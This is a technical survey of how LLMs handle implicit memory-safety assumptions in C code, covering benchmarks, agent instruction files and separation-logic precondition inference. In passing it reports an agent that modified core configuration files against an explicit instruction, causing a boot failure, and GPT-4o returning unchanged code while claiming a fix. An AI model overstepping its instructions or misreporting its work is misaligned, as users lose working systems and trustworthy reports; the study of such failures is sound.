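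A model can also fill the gap by guarding against more than it needs to. Lin and colleagues saw GPT-4o guard pointers even where no guard was required. In *AppForge* (2025), a benchmark for building complete apps, GPT-5 added safeguards that the task did not require: its code replaced a null search query with an empty string, tested optional parts of the screen for null and tried several fallbacks when navigation failed.

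Models still leave out checks that their code needs. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) covers 86,726 compilation and runtime errors in code from seven models. Missing boundary checks and unsafe memory assumptions recur throughout.

It may seem that an unnecessary check does no harm. Take `reset_score` with a guard:

```c
void reset_score(struct user *u) {
    if (u == NULL)
        return;
    u->score = 0;
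}
```

The call `reset_score(find_user(7))` can no longer dereference a null pointer. But if user 7 does not exist, nothing happens and the caller isn't informed. The guarded version has this triple:

{u is null, or u points to a record} reset_score(u) {u is null, or u->score is 0}

The guard weakens both the precondition and the postcondition of the original. Code that relies on the score being zero is still correct only if `u` is not null.

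The guard does more harm if the program is supposed to guarantee that user 7 exists, perhaps because it creates that record at startup. Such a guarantee is an invariant, a condition that should hold throughout the program's run. A null result then means something has already gone wrong, such as a failed startup or a corrupted table. The program would probably crash at this line without the guard, close to the evidence of the fault. The guard lets it continue without the record, so the first visible symptom may appear much later in unrelated code.

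Unnecessary checks also mislead readers. Engler and colleagues' tools treat a null test as a sign that the pointer may be null, and a programmer would probably do the same. Someone who sees the guard in `reset_score` may add similar guards to the functions that call it, until nobody can tell which pointers are allowed to be null.

There are still good reasons to add defensive checks. A null dereference can do worse than crash the program. Callers also change, so a guard that is unnecessary today may be needed after the next edit. A check has little downside where data arrives from a user or the network, since no invariant of the program can guarantee what that data will be. A guard can also report the error instead of silently ignoring it. `reset_score` could return an error code or use `assert(u != NULL)`, which stops the program and reports the line, although programmers often compile assertions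 out of the released version.

*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) instructs agents to validate at the entry point and keep guards minimal and non-redundant, with the aim of getting the benefit of defensive checks without the clutter. It also warns that "a defensive check that rejects a valid case is a new bug". A guard before `memcpy` that returned an error for every null pointer could be an example, since it would reject the empty strings that the draft C standard allows.

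Whether a check is excessive depends on what the agent could have known. The benchmark *ParanoiaEval* (2026) measures unnecessary defensive work, including guards, fallbacks and repeated verification. Its labelling depends on whether an action would have been reasonable without some decisive fact that was available. By that test, the guard in `reset_score` is a sensible precaution unless it is written down somewhere in the project that `u` is never null. Some of the clutter therefore results from missing information.

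Simply counting checks can reward the clutter. Li and colleagues score a generated method with the following index, where A is the set of distinct conditions in the generated code and B the set in the human-written version:

(|A ∩ B| + |A \ B|) / |B| − 1

The first term counts shared conditions and the second counts extra ones. Together they count every condition in A, so the index reduces to |A| / |B| − 1. An irrelevant extra condition therefore cancels out a necessary one that is missing. By this measure, 43.1% of the generated code was less robust than the human code, which means only that it had fewer conditions. The manual reading of 400 methods is better evidence of real omissions.

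The researchers then tried raising the score of the token `if` whenever it ranked among the top three. The smaller Qwen model went from 1.97 conditions per method to 5.40, compared with 2.03 in the human code. The share of tasks it solved fell from 39.1% to 37.0%. One of the DeepSeek models roughly doubled its conditions and solved slightly more tasks, so extra checks do not always break the code.

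### Writing a better prompt

Programmers can state the conditions in the prompt, but models follow requirements less reliably when there are many of them. Yang and colleagues measured 98.7% compliance when a prompt contained one requirement. With 19 requirements, average compliance fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for a Llama model. Some requirements conflicted with each other, but compliance with others fell without any obvious conflict.

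In the constraint-decay study, Dente and colleagues began with tasks that specified only a web framework, then added up to three constraints: a layered architecture, a particular database, and a library for accessing it. Eight combinations of model and agent software did reasonably well on the loosest tasks, but the share of test assertions they passed was an average of 30 percentage points lower on the strictest tasks.

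The agents mostly obeyed the constraints, but their services worked less well. Separate checks examined the code for violations, and ignoring those violations changed the average drop only from 30 points to 28. Requiring the PostgreSQL database lowered scores by about 19 points and requiring the layered architecture by about 9, while naming a database library made almost no difference. A database requires queries that an agent can get wrong, whereas the statement "`u` is never null" adds no work of that kind, so the 30-point drop is a poor prediction of what would happen if a prompt stated memory conditions. The models in the study are also older than the best ones available in late 2026.

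Agents sometimes violate explicit instructions. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) describes an incident in which a user told an agent not to modify any existing code, but the agent changed core configuration files and caused a boot failure.

A team can put the conditions in an instruction file, commonly called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that agents read at the start of a session, instead of repeating them in every prompt. According to *Agent READMEs* (2025), these files document things like architecture, test commands and coding conventions. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a census that found agent instructions in 26.3% of 22,854 popular GitHub repositories.

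So far, the files have not clearly made agents' code more correct. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found no significant improvement in performance, even though agents followed the instructions well and tested more thoroughly. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) detected no benefit to correctness in three Python repositories, but the experiment could have missed an effect smaller than about 10 to 15 percentage points. The files can also go out of date because people rarely delete old instructions. One experiment cited in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* found that agents follow the files' instructions less closely as a session goes on.

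These results mostly concern general guidance, so a precise rule such as "each item owns its label, which must be null or a heap block" might still help. Such a rule would have prevented some of the `set_label` errors if somebody had known to write it.

That proviso is the main weakness of the reply. A programmer cannot list a condition they don't know about, and some conditions do not exist until the model writes the code. For example, the aliasing assumption in `set_label` came only from the order of its lines.

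A general instruction to check everything avoids the need for a list, but it gave Li and colleagues mixed results. Their prompt asked for input validation, boundary checks and error handling. It increased the number of conditions for three of five models, made no difference for one and slightly reduced the number for another.

### Asking before writing

A model could also ask the programmer about whatever the prompt leaves open. Wu's summary of this research describes two methods for getting models to ask and a benchmark that tests whether they do. To find ambiguity, ClarifyGPT checks whether pieces of generated code are consistent with each other, then asks about the differences. ClarifyCoder trains models to favor asking over answering. On HumanEvalComm, a benchmark of deliberately incomplete or contradictory tasks, models usually wrote code without asking.

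"Can `u` be null?" would be worth asking for `reset_score` if the programmer knows the answer or can look it up. But the consistency method only raises a question when the pieces of code disagree, so it would miss this one if they all omit the null check. Wu's own objection is that questions asked in advance cover what might matter, while the programmer needs to know what the model actually decided and can learn that only from the finished code.

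## How often generated code is unsafe in its setting

Several experiments have tested finished code for memory errors, either by placing a generated function in an existing program or by running it on inputs that crashed an earlier version. None separates broken assumptions from ordinary bugs, so their failure rates include both.

### Regenerating functions in real C projects

In 2024, Lin and colleagues ran the experiment closest to this problem, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They chose 19 open-source C projects, each with at least 6,000 lines and past reports of null dereferences, leaks or use-after-free errors. From these they took 49 functions with past vulnerabilities, and another 53 at random from those that handle pointers and have no history of safety problems.

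The researchers removed each function and asked the models to write it again. The prompt contained the function's header, a comment describing its task, and about 100 lines of code on each side of a call to it. Each model wrote five versions of every function, for 1,020 versions in all. The researchers then searched these for memory errors by hand and with Pulse, the static analyser that SILC builds on.

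| Original functions | Model | Versions | Compiled | Manifest bugs | Reported bug rate | New latent bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 with past vulnerabilities | GPT-3.5 | 245 | 86 (35%) | 52 | 52% | 59 |
| 49 with past vulnerabilities | GPT-4o | 245 | 84 (34%) | 46 | 55% | 94 |
| 53 without | GPT-3.5 | 265 | 211 (80%) | 84 | 40% | 99 |
| 53 without | GPT-4o | 265 | 218 (82%) | 75 | 34% | 107 |

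The functions without past vulnerabilities were generally shorter, which may be why more of their new versions compiled. Lin and colleagues also suspected that vulnerable originals in the training data had made the models more likely to write unsafe code in the first set.

Leaks were more common than null dereferences in both sets. The researchers suggest this is because GPT-4o tends to guard pointers with null checks, which do not prevent leaks. Checks inside a generated function also do not help if the function returns null and the existing caller dereferences the result.

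### What the SILC percentages count

The percentages are supposed to describe functions, but the table lists bug counts, and one function can have several bugs. In OpenNDS, the project with the `t_client` struct, all five of GPT-4o's versions compiled, and together they had ten manifest bugs.

This makes the rates for the first set unreliable. GPT-3.5 had 52 bugs in 86 compiled functions, which is 60%, not the reported 52%. GPT-4o had 46 bugs in 84 functions, which matches the reported 55%, but according to the project-by-project figures, at most 40 of those functions (48%) can be unsafe. The counts of functions that reproduced the original bug are more reliable, at 33 of 86 for GPT-3.5 (38%) and 28 of 84 for GPT-4o (33%).

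For the second set, the rates of 40% and 34% are upper limits on the share of compiled functions that were unsafe. A summary line in the paper instead gives 28% to 32%, which matches the same bug counts divided by all 265 versions, including those that did not compile.

The second set is also narrower than a reader would expect from "19 projects". Its 53 functions come from five projects, and 34 of them are from the multimedia framework GPAC.

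Lin and colleagues did not test whether the functions worked, so a version that compiled but did nothing could count as safe. They conclude that the models wrote safer code than the developers had for the 49 functions, but the developers' versions were all vulnerable, so the comparison could hardly have favoured the developers.

The last column comes closest of anything in these studies to a count of assumptions, since latent bugs depend on what callers do. The second set had 206 latent bugs in 429 compiled functions, about one for every two functions. But the counts are very uneven, and in the first set eight versions of a single function from the Atheme project account for 91 of the 153 latent bugs. The researchers also did not check whether a project's documentation already stated the conditions. The column therefore cannot show what share of functions had an implicit assumption.

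### Generated patches compared with human ones

Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, compared generated code directly with what developers had written. They took 212 commits, or recorded changes, from eight C projects including FFmpeg and wolfSSL. Of these, 187 fixed bugs and 25 added small features. GPT-4o and two smaller open models, Ministral3 and Qwen3-Coder, received the affected file and a prompt based on the commit message, and had one attempt at each change. The researchers then ran Clang's static analyser on the human and generated versions:

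| Issue | Human | GPT-4o | Ministral3 | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null dereference | 23 | 18 | 16 | 9 |
| Use-after-free or double free | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Uninitialised variable | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe cast | 34 | 64 | 72 | 9 |
| Undeclared name | 0 | 31 | 50 | 20 |
| Syntax or semantic error | 0 | 40 | 45 | 1 |
| Empty or partial code | 0 | 0 | 7 | 44 |

GPT-4o's code had 159 issues, compared with 61 in the human code. Undeclared names and syntax errors, which the compiler would catch, account for 71 of the 98 extra issues. Another 30 are unsafe casts, which convert a value to an unsuitable type, such as a pointer to a single character. Null dereferences were slightly rarer than in the human code.

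Qwen3-Coder's low numbers are misleading because 44 of its commits were empty or partial, and missing code contains no dereferences. The researchers also could not run the model on 14 of the wolfSSL commits because the files were too large for the laptop they used.

The comparison gives no evidence that GPT-4o handled null worse than people did, but it is a weak test of assumptions about callers because Clang's analyser normally examines one source file at a time. If `find_user` and `reset_score` were in different files, the analyser would miss a null result passed from `find_user` to `reset_score`.

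One of the commits does concern a broken assumption, in Collections-C, a library of data structures. The library's hash table passed its stored keys to `strcmp`, which requires non-null arguments, but the table also allowed a null key. The developers fixed this by adding a null check. GPT-4o's prompt included the commit message, which mentioned the null key, but GPT-4o returned the code unchanged, with a statement that it had fixed the problem.

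The projects' own tests would often have missed such failures. GPT-4o's code passed the test suite for 124 of the 143 commits where the researchers could run one. They also inspected its code for all 212 commits by hand and judged only 69 correct. Many of the original commits lacked a test for what they changed.

### Errors in standalone programs

The 86,726 errors in *Unreliable in Practice?* come from programs written for programming contests. The number does not show how often generated code is unsafe, because the researchers selected only programs that failed to compile or stopped with an error. The seven models are also older or smaller models, such as GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5.

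The paper can show which errors are common among the failures. With an ordinary prompt, out-of-bounds accesses made up 51% of runtime errors in C and 60% in C++, while null dereferences made up 2% to 3%. SILC's bug rates, which leave out bounds errors, could therefore miss a large group of errors. However, the 51% and 60% may be too high, because the language model used to categorize the errors tended to label crashes "out of bounds" when there was little diagnostic information.

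A contest program has no callers, but it still makes assumptions about its input. Wrong assumptions about the input format cause 26% of runtime errors in Java and 22% in Rust, but only 4% in C++ and 1% in C. The C programs did not necessarily assume less, because the usual input functions in C skip blank lines and carry on with wrong values, while Java and Rust tend to stop with an error. A study that counts crashes will therefore miss many of these assumptions in C.

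### Later models and coding agents

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are now far behind the best models. *SecRepoBench* (Shen, Dilgren and colleagues, 2025) tests later models on 318 tasks from 27 C and C++ projects. Each task removes a piece of code where developers once fixed a vulnerability, and the model has to fill the gap. A solution succeeds if it passes the project's relevant tests and does not crash on an input that triggered the original vulnerability.

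GPT-4o succeeded on 19.5% of the tasks and GPT-5 on 39.3%. The best coding agent, which combined OpenAI's o3 with the agent software OpenHands, reached 53.5%. Agents can explore the whole project, which helped more with correctness than with safety. Running GPT-5 inside OpenHands raised the share of its solutions that passed the functional tests from 54.1% to 79.6%, but the share that passed the security test only from 61.3% to 66.0%.

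*SecureVibeBench* (2025) reconstructs the situations in which human developers introduced memory errors, including changes that span several files. The best agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced code that was both correct and secure in 23.8% of cases.

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, October 2026) tested six recent models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven languages. For each vulnerability, an agent had to rewrite the affected functions in one task, whole files in another and a larger part of the project in the third. The instructions described what the code should do and never mentioned security. Hidden tests then checked whether the code worked and whether it was secure.

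Across the six models, 34.3% of attempts at memory-safety tasks were both functional and secure. The figure was 30.0% for all tasks in C and 19.4% for C++, although the C++ tasks came from only six vulnerabilities. The models passed the functional tests on 74% to 91% of all tasks, so most failures were in security.

These numbers don't measure how often an ordinary generated function is unsafe, because every task centres on a known weakness. Wu and colleagues also deliberately favoured large projects and vulnerabilities that had taken extensive changes to fix.

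The models still did best on memory safety. At the other extreme, they succeeded in fewer than 1% of attempts when the task was to avoid exposing private information. The researchers attribute this difference to null, bounds and lifetime checks being "local to the code being written", so careful code includes them anyway, whereas the model has to guess at an unstated policy about who may see what.

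That fits null checks better than lifetimes or buffer lengths, which a function often cannot check. The memory-safety category combines all these errors, so the result does not show whether the models handled lifetimes as well as they handled null.

Wu and colleagues reran four of the models with one extra sentence asking for code that was secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities. Three of them improved by 16 to 22 percentage points overall, with almost no change in how often their code worked, and reached about 50% on memory safety. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only one point. The three that improved could therefore supply some of the missing protections when asked, even though the added sentence named no specific conditions. A general request for checks had worked less consistently on the small models that Li, He and colleagues tested.

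Security experts read 20 failed attempts per model and found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the project's published code from memory, including the vulnerability, so some failures had little to do with how the models judged the situation.

### How nearby code changes the result

Lin and colleagues noticed GPT-4o imitating nearby code but did not vary that code to test the effect. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues ran that test on five recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (November 2026).

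They prepared 20 tasks from five C and C++ projects. For each task, they again removed the code at the site of a known memory error and asked an agent to write it. They used the same task description and gap to fill in two copies of each project, which differed only in similar code elsewhere. That code was mostly safe in one copy, with a bounds check for example, and mostly unsafe in the other.

All five models did worse when the similar code was unsafe. The share of solutions that compiled and withstood the known attack was lower by 25 to 49 percentage points, with an average of 35. GPT-5.6 Sol fell furthest, from 91% to 42%.

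Since nothing else differed, the similar code must have caused the drop. This is the best evidence so far about where a model's assumptions come from. The researchers also confirmed that each project contained the information needed to write the missing code safely, so the agents could have worked out the condition.

The C and C++ experiment has no neutral version of the projects, so it can't separate the harm from bad examples from the help of good ones. In a parallel experiment on web applications, which does have a neutral version, unsafe neighbouring applications lowered the success rate by an average of 3.4 points, and safe ones raised it by 4.4. These effects were much smaller than in the C and C++ experiment, perhaps because the agents did not need the neighbouring applications to do the task.

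Instructions changed how much the agents copied. Telling them to follow the project's style widened the gap in the C and C++ tasks to between 39 and 55 points. Warning them not to bring in bugs from existing code, or reminding them about security in general, narrowed it to between 11 and 32 points.

The researchers also asked three of the models to review their unsafe solutions for bugs, and the models identified the error in 70% of cases on average. When asked in a separate conversation why they had written the code that way, the models pointed to similar unsafe code in 76.5% of cases, an explanation the experiment supports. Models rarely mentioned the error without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 warned of it at the end of 11.8% of its unsafe solutions, Claude Opus 5 did so in 5.9%, and the other three models never did.

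Sun and colleagues checked only that the code compiled and that one known input did not crash it, so their success rates are less informative than the differences between the two copies.

### Telling a broken assumption from an ordinary bug

A crash shows that some condition failed, but not whether anyone had stated the condition or whether the caller or the function should have ensured it. SILC counts a manifest bug when the existing program passes a null buffer to a generated function that assumed the buffer was not null. It also counts one when a generated function allocates a block and loses the only pointer to it, which is an ordinary bug because the memory leaks whatever the caller does.

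The benchmarks based on known crashes can also miss unsafe assumptions because they run the function inside the current program, usually on one attack. If every current caller happens to supply a long enough buffer, a function that assumes this will pass the test, even though a later caller could break the assumption.

To measure assumptions directly, researchers would have to list the conditions under which each generated function is safe, check which are stated in the prompt or interface, and see which of the unstated ones existing callers violate. SILC's latent bugs cover part of the first step for three kinds of error. Alternatively, researchers could keep a generated function fixed and vary its callers, the reverse of what Sun and colleagues did.

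## Deriving assumptions from code by logic

Some static analysers can work out from a function's code alone what it needs to run safely, before it has any callers. Pulse, the analyser that SILC builds on, is one of them. According to *Patch Space Exploration using Static Analysis Feedback* (2023), Pulse translates a C program into a simpler intermediate language, then executes it with symbols in place of actual values. At each step it keeps a description of memory, written in separation logic.

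### Describing memory

A formula in separation logic describes only the memory that matters at some point in the program. The basic pieces are these:

| Notation | Memory it describes |
|---|---|
| emp | None |
| x ↦ X | One cell, the variable `x`, which contains the value X |
| X ↦ W | One cell, at address X, which contains the value W |
| X ↦̸ | One cell, at address X, which the program has freed |
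| A * B | Memory that splits into two separate parts, one described by A and the other by B |

Lowercase letters stand for program variables and capitals for values. A variable also counts as a memory cell, so describing a pointer `x` to the integer 5 takes two parts, x ↦ X * X ↦ 5. Ordinary facts follow ∧, which means "and". The formula x ↦ X ∧ X = null describes a null pointer.

The star is the separating conjunction, which joins formulas about separate parts of memory. The formula X ↦ 1 * Y ↦ 2 therefore implies that X and Y are different addresses, which rules out aliasing. No memory satisfies X ↦ 1 * X ↦ 1, because a single cell cannot belong to both parts.

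The star also lets an analyser ignore the rest of the program. If {P} C {Q} is valid, the frame rule makes {P * R} C {Q * R} valid for any R, as long as C does not change a variable that appears in R. *Incorrectness Separation Logic with Arrays and Pointer Arithmetic* (Lee and Nakazawa, 2025) illustrates this with a program that allocates two cells, stores 1 and 2 in them, and frees the first. A description of `free` needs to cover only the first cell, and by the frame rule the second still contains 2 afterwards.

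### Bi-abduction: what is missing and what is left over

When an analyser reaches an instruction or a call, it has one description, p, of the memory it knows about and another, q, of the memory the instruction needs. The two rarely match. Bi-abduction looks for a missing part m and a left-over part f that make up the difference:

p * m ⊢ q * f

The sign ⊢ ("entails") means that any memory that fits the left side also fits the right. Suppose the analyser has established A ↦ 1 * B ↦ 2 and the next instruction requires B ↦ 2 * C ↦ 3. Then m is C ↦ 3 and f is A ↦ 1, and both sides describe the same three cells.

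Abduction is reasoning from a result back to a hypothesis that would explain it. In *Compositional Shape Analysis by means of Bi-Abduction*, Calcagno, Distefano and colleagues used it to analyse functions without their callers, hypothesising that the caller has supplied the missing memory. According to *Shared Abduction and Biabductive Loop Acceleration* (2025), no other reasoning principle behind this type of analysis can handle program fragments this way, and a newly generated function is such a fragment.

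Brotherston, Gorogiannis and Kanovich (2016), in *Biabduction (and Related Problems) in Array Separation Logic*, give an example with buffers. The function inserts a message of `k` bytes at the start of a buffer of `n` bytes:

```c
void shift_put(char *msg, int k, char *b, int n) {
    memmove(b + k, b, n - k);   /* make room */
    memcpy(b, msg, k);          /* insert the message */
}
```

The first call needs the `n` bytes of `b`. The second needs the first `k` bytes of `b` and also `k` bytes at `msg`, which are not yet in the analyser's description of memory. The `k` bytes at `msg` are therefore the missing part, and the rest of `b` is the left-over part. Adding the missing part to what the first call needs gives a precondition for the whole function: `k` is less than `n`, `msg` has `k` bytes, `b` has `n` bytes, and the two ranges do not overlap.

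Nobody had to write down the buffer lengths or the ban on overlap. The ban is slightly stricter than memory safety requires. If `msg` pointed into `b` beyond its first `k` bytes, the function would probably insert the wrong text but would still access only valid memory.

### The three cases of `set`

Lin and colleagues show how SILC analyses a function that stores a number through a pointer:

```c
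void set(int *x, int v) {
    *x = v;
}
```

The analyser starts knowing only that the parameters have some values, so p is x ↦ X * v ↦ V. It has three built-in summaries for a store: one for a valid address, one for null and one for a freed cell. It tries each of them:

| Case | What the summary needs (q) | Missing part (m) | Left-over part (f) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | x ↦ X * v ↦ V * X ↦ W | X ↦ W | emp | The cell at X now contains V |
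| Null | x ↦ X ∧ X = null | X = null | v ↦ V | Error |
| Freed | x ↦ X * X ↦̸ | X ↦̸ | v ↦ V | Error |

Adding each missing part to p gives the precondition of one summary of `set`:

```text
[x ↦ X * v ↦ V * X ↦ W]     set(x, v)  [ok:  x ↦ X * v ↦ V * X ↦ V]
[x ↦ X * v ↦ V ∧ X = null]  set(x, v)  [err: x ↦ X * v ↦ V ∧ X = null]
[x ↦ X * v ↦ V * X ↦̸]      set(x, v)  [err: x ↦ X * v ↦ V * X ↦̸]
```

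The implicit assumption of `set` is that `x` points to a live cell, which is the missing part of the first case, X ↦ W. Negating the two error cases would give a slightly weaker condition, that `x` is neither null nor freed. An uninitialised pointer could meet that condition and still be invalid.

### How the missing part travels back

`set` has only one statement, so whatever that statement lacks is immediately a precondition. In a longer function, a condition may arise at a point where the caller's variables are no longer involved. Le and colleagues work through such a case for Pulse-X, a research analyser closely related to Pulse. Renamed and written in C, the function is:

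```c
void set_through(int **y, int v) {
    int *z = *y;
    *z = v;
}
```

The first line reads the cell that `y` points to, so the missing part is Y ↦ W. The analyser adds it to the precondition and continues with `z` containing W. The second line then needs a live cell at address W. A caller cannot see `z`, but W is also the value that `*y` had when the function started, so the analyser can add this condition to the precondition too. The safe case requires `y` to point to a live cell that contains the address of a live cell.

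Either `y` or `*y` may be null or refer to freed memory, which gives four error cases. When the first line fails, the analyser ends that case without continuing to the second.

Function calls work the same way. The analyser summarises a function before its callers, then uses the summary in place of the function's body. Take a caller of `set`:

```c
void store_one(void) {
    int *p = malloc(sizeof(int));
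    set(p, 1);
    free(p);
}
```

If `malloc` returns null, the analyser has already established everything that the null case of `set` requires. The missing part is empty, so `store_one` can fail no matter what its callers do. If `store_one` instead received `p` as a parameter, "p is null" would be missing again, and the analyser would add it to the precondition of `store_one` and then pass it up the chain of callers.

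### Proving that an error can happen

The summaries above use square brackets because they belong to incorrectness separation logic, which Raad and others introduced in 2020. A triple [p] C [ok: q] or [p] C [err: q] is valid if every state in q is reachable by running C from some state in p. A Hoare triple {P} C {Q} is instead valid if every end state that C can reach from P satisfies Q.

Lee and Nakazawa show the difference between Hoare triples and incorrectness triples with the assignment x := y and the precondition "true". With the postcondition "true", the Hoare triple is valid because any result satisfies it. The incorrectness triple is invalid because "true" includes the state x = 1, y = 2, and no run of x := y ends in that state. With the postcondition "x = y and x is between 0 and 10", the incorrectness triple is valid because the assignment can reach every such state. The Hoare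 triple is invalid because the assignment can also reach x = y = 10, which the postcondition excludes.

An analyser that uses incorrectness triples can discard end states, because if every state in q is reachable, so is every state in any subset of q. The analyser can therefore follow a few paths, ignore the others, and still be right about any error it finds. But if it finds no error, there may be one on a path it ignored.

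In Hoare-style reasoning, a proof has to cover every path, so a successful proof rules out errors. According to *Outcome Logic* (2024), Infer, an older analyser from Meta, often fails to prove that bugs are absent, but a failed proof is not evidence that a bug exists. Le and colleagues explain that Infer therefore had to rely on rules of thumb to decide which failed proofs to report.

The logic also needs the mark for freed memory because the frame rule would otherwise produce a false triple. Suppose `free` turned X ↦ W into emp. Adding X ↦ W to both sides would give the precondition X ↦ W * X ↦ W, which no state can satisfy, and the postcondition X ↦ W, which some states satisfy. The triple would be false because no run can reach those states from a state that satisfies the precondition. With the mark, the postcondition becomes X ↦̸ * X ↦ W, which no state can satisfy either, so the triple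 is no longer false.

An "ok" triple in these summaries shows that a function can finish safely, but not that it always will. For example, `store_one` has a valid "ok" triple with an empty precondition because `malloc` usually succeeds, but the function can still crash. The distinction doesn't matter for `set`, which always does the same thing from a given starting state. In general, a guarantee also requires the Hoare-style triple. *Outcome Logic* proposes specifications that serve both purposes by listing reachable outcomes that together cover every run.

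### Why analysers withhold latent bugs

Le and colleagues define an error as manifest if, from every possible start state, some run reaches it. The failure in `store_one` is manifest because `malloc` can return null in any state. All other errors are latent, including the null and freed cases of `set`. A function that fails only when its argument is 7 has a latent error, as does one that fails only if `malloc` returns one particular address.

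*Outcome Logic* (2023) points out that this definition covers all start states, as a Hoare triple does, which makes it hard to express in incorrectness logic. In practice, Pulse-X checks simpler conditions, mainly that the precondition is empty and that the end state does not depend on particular values. It also relaxes the first condition for code such as `free(x); *x = 2;`. The error there requires `x` to point to live memory at the start, but any caller that gets safely past `free` will hit it.

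Le and colleagues ran Pulse-X on an old version of OpenSSL and found 306 issues. Pulse-X reports only manifest errors, leaks, and null dereferences in `main`, which left 26 reports. OpenSSL's developers had since fixed 19 of them (73%). Infer reported 80 issues, of which the developers had fixed 39 (49%). Pulse-X also found the other 41 but classed them as latent. Meta adopted a slightly looser version of this reporting rule in Pulse, which cut false alarms enough for the company to turn on null checks for millions of lines of code.

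One of the 280 issues that Pulse-X withheld concerns `file_ctrl`, which reads a field through its parameter `b` and crashes if `b` is null. Years later, the developers still hadn't changed the code, presumably because nobody passes null, and a report would only have annoyed them. Le and colleagues describe most of the 280 as true specifications that a person might reasonably call false alarms.

Those 280 are the interesting part of the output for anyone looking for implicit assumptions. The summary of `file_ctrl` contains a condition that its callers must meet. Lin and colleagues use such conditions in SILC, which also records which side is responsible for each piece of memory.

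The policy of withholding latent bugs also hides some real ones. OpenSSL's `chopup_args` allocates an array only if a count is zero, then writes to the array without checking that the allocation worked. The error depends on the count, so it is latent. But `main` sets the count to zero before the call, and the developers fixed the bug after Infer reported it in 2015. Pulse-X could have reported it at the call in `main`, but 20 conditional statements and two loops come before that call, and the analyser reached its limit on the number of cases before it got there.

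Even the call `reset_score(find_user(7))` may contain only a latent error, because `find_user` returns null when its table has no entry for user 7. Until the analyser reaches the code that fills the table, it treats the missing user as another condition on the start state.

### Sufficient, necessary and weakest preconditions

The precondition of a function can mean different things depending on which guarantee is wanted. A precondition is sufficient if the function is safe whenever it holds, and necessary if the function is certain to fail whenever it does not hold. Cousot, Cousot and colleagues (2013), in *Automatic Inference of Necessary Preconditions*, argue that tools should infer the necessary kind. A C version of one of their examples is:

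```c
int get(int x, int *a) {
    if (x >= 0)
        return *a;
    return -1;
}
```

| Condition | Sufficient? | Necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| `a` points to a live integer | Yes | No, because `get(-1, NULL)` is safe |
| `x` is negative, or `a` is not null | No, because `a` may point to freed memory | Yes |
| `x` is negative, or `a` points to a live integer | Yes | Yes |

The last condition is the weakest precondition, meaning the sufficient condition that excludes the fewest callers. Here it is also a necessary condition, but a weakest precondition isn't always necessary. Suppose `get` had no parameter `x` and read `*a` only when a call to `malloc` failed. A caller could then guarantee safety only by passing a valid pointer. But a call with a null pointer would usually run without error, so a valid pointer would not be a necessary condition.

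Cousot and colleagues object that sufficient preconditions burden callers too much. A tool that inferred "`a` points to a live integer" for `get` would warn about the harmless call `get(-1, NULL)`. Mehmet (2017), in a reading-group note on the paper, gives one reason this happens often: tools have to approximate loops, which makes the inferred condition stronger than it needs to be. Breaking a necessary condition, by contrast, is always an error. Cousot and colleagues implemented their method in an analyser called Clousot and, according to their slides, improved its precision by 9% to 21% with very few false positives.

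That is a good argument for a tool that reports errors to programmers, but a weaker one for a tool that has to make generated code safe. A program can meet every necessary condition and still crash, as `get` does when `a` points to freed memory. Someone adding the function to a program needs a sufficient condition, ideally the weakest one, which is why the definition of an implicit assumption uses the weakest sufficient condition.

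Two other approaches address this more directly. *Counterexample-Guided Precondition Inference* (Seghir and Kroening, 2013) generates preconditions that are necessary and sufficient, so any violation is a real error. *Sufficient Incorrectness Logic* (2023) starts from an error and works backwards to the inputs that can cause it. Ideally, this would find every dangerous input, and the assumption would be that none of them occur. Earlier incorrectness logics are less suited to this because their rules follow the program forwards, and running them backwards can require what the paper calls an "ingenious guess".

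### Loops and array bounds

Loops cause trouble for all of these methods. For example, the test function `array_3` sets `n` elements of an array to 7. Pulse-X handles a loop by repeating its body up to a fixed number of times, so it can infer that the function needs one element when `n` is 1 and two when `n` is 2, but not the general rule that it needs `n` elements. For the same reason, it cannot describe a linked list of unknown length.

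A Hoare-style analyser has to account for any number of loop iterations, so it needs a loop invariant, a statement that stays true on every iteration. Invariants are difficult to find, so Le and colleagues chose to avoid them. That is reasonable for finding bugs, because one failing run is enough to show a bug, but an assumption has to hold for all runs.

Pulse-X's formulas also describe single cells, but a bounds condition covers a whole range. In the `shift_put` example, Brotherston and colleagues use a formula, array(a, b), for a continuous block of all the cells from address a to address b. They prove that bi-abduction with these blocks is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Their algorithm picks an order for all the relevant addresses and adds it to the missing part. The resulting precondition may exclude a safe caller just because its arrays are in a different order in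 memory.

Lee and Nakazawa add blocks of variable length to incorrectness separation logic. Their extension also records where each allocated block begins, so it can express the error in `free(array + 1)`, which passes an address in the middle of a block. They prove that every valid triple in their system has a proof, given an oracle that decides every entailment. The work is theoretical so far and has no analyser.

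*Array-Carrying Symbolic Execution for Function Contract Generation* (Lu, Ke and colleagues, 2026) presents a working tool that summarises loops over arrays instead of repeating them. The tool calls a separate program to find facts about each loop, then carries those facts, and the range of elements the loop changed, through the rest of the function. One example, a function from the cryptographic library openHiTLS, adds large numbers and stores the result in an array `rr`. Its first loop handles four elements at a time, and its second handles any that remain. After k rounds, the first loop has written elements 0 to 4k − 1, and the second writes elements 4k to n − 1. The tool joins the two ranges to get 0 to n − 1, the elements the function may change.

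A reader can infer from this that `rr` must have room for `n` elements, but the tool does not produce that precondition. It takes a precondition as input, allows any array index, and assumes that different arrays do not overlap. The range also covers only the elements that the function writes. For a function that searches an array, the tool correctly reports that nothing changes, but the caller must still supply an array long enough to read.

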